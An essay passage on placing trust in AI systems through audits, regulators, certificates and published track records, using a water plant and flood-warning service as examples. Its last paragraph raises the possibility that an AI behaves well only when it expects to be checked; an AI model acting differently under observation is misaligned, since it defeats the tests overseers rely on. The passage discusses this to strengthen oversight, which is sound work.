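The residents who drink the plant's water can't test the AI or the operator. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting people and institutions that are trustworthy and not trusting those that aren't. By that argument, trying to make the residents trust AI more would be a mistake. To place trust well, people need evidence that somebody is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task.

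On this view, we can't tell whether a survey showing a fall in trust in AI is good or bad news until we know whether the systems deserved that trust. Telling people that a human is involved can also mislead them. Laux cites research which found that people initially trust an AI more when they learn this. Their extra trust is misplaced if that human has no time or authority to intervene.

Residents therefore have to rely on people who can do the testing. The plant tests its operators, an auditor examines the plant's records, and a regulator checks the auditor. The resulting certificate is useful only if it is hard to get for an unsafe system. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and a strict auditor certifies 95 per cent of the safe ones and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. A certified system then has an 83 per cent chance of being safe. If a lenient auditor certifies all the safe systems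 and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones, the chance is only 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance without a certificate.

A simple track record can be even more useful to the public. Suppose an AI-based flood service reports that it issued 20 warnings last year, that floods followed 9 of them, and that one flood came without a warning. A resident doesn't need to understand the AI to see that a warning means roughly a 45 per cent chance of a flood. If moving her car takes ten minutes, she should move it. Laux likewise argues that information about oversight must be in a form that ordinary people can absorb.

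A resident can ask whether a warning service publishes its mistakes, and trust it less if it doesn't. This kind of scepticism is more practical than asking everyone to doubt whatever AI tells them.

### Captured auditors and slow regulators

All this assumes that the institutions are trustworthy, which a sceptic might reasonably doubt. Laux warns that auditors who depend on large AI companies for repeat business may be reluctant to fail them. Rotating auditors would help, and so would competition between oversight bodies with similar expertise. But if companies can choose among competing auditors, they may pick the most lenient, so it would be safer for a regulator to assign the auditors.

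Auditors should also publish how often they refuse a certificate. The public would have reason to question an auditor that has never refused one, though its clients might have been unusually good. A second, independent audit is valuable too. In the example above, a system that passed two strict audits would have a 96 per cent chance of being safe if the auditors' errors were unrelated.

More auditing isn't always better, though. O'Neill complained in her lectures that targets and audits can distract professionals from their real work and damage the trust they are meant to support. Robodebt's targets had a similar effect. The EDPS adds that institutionalised distrust may fail if an organisation's own norms are biased. Several reviewers may then approve the same bad decisions.

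The charge that institutions are too slow is harder to answer. Laux said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that technology is changing exponentially while laws and institutions change bit by bit, and that an international standard on human oversight was nowhere near complete. Article 14 was also postponed by 16 months for many systems. A company may replace a version of an AI before an auditor has finished certifying it.

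Making certificates expire when a system changes significantly would solve part of the problem. The water plant could keep its recorded incidents and run each new version of the AI on them before the operators use it. This would take far less time than writing a standard, but the operators would also need new tests because they might respond differently to the new version. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to run such tests.

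Tests on past incidents can't rule out the possibility that an AI behaves well only when it expects somebody to check. Institutions can guard against this by limiting what the AI controls and keeping a person in charge of any action that would be hard to undo.
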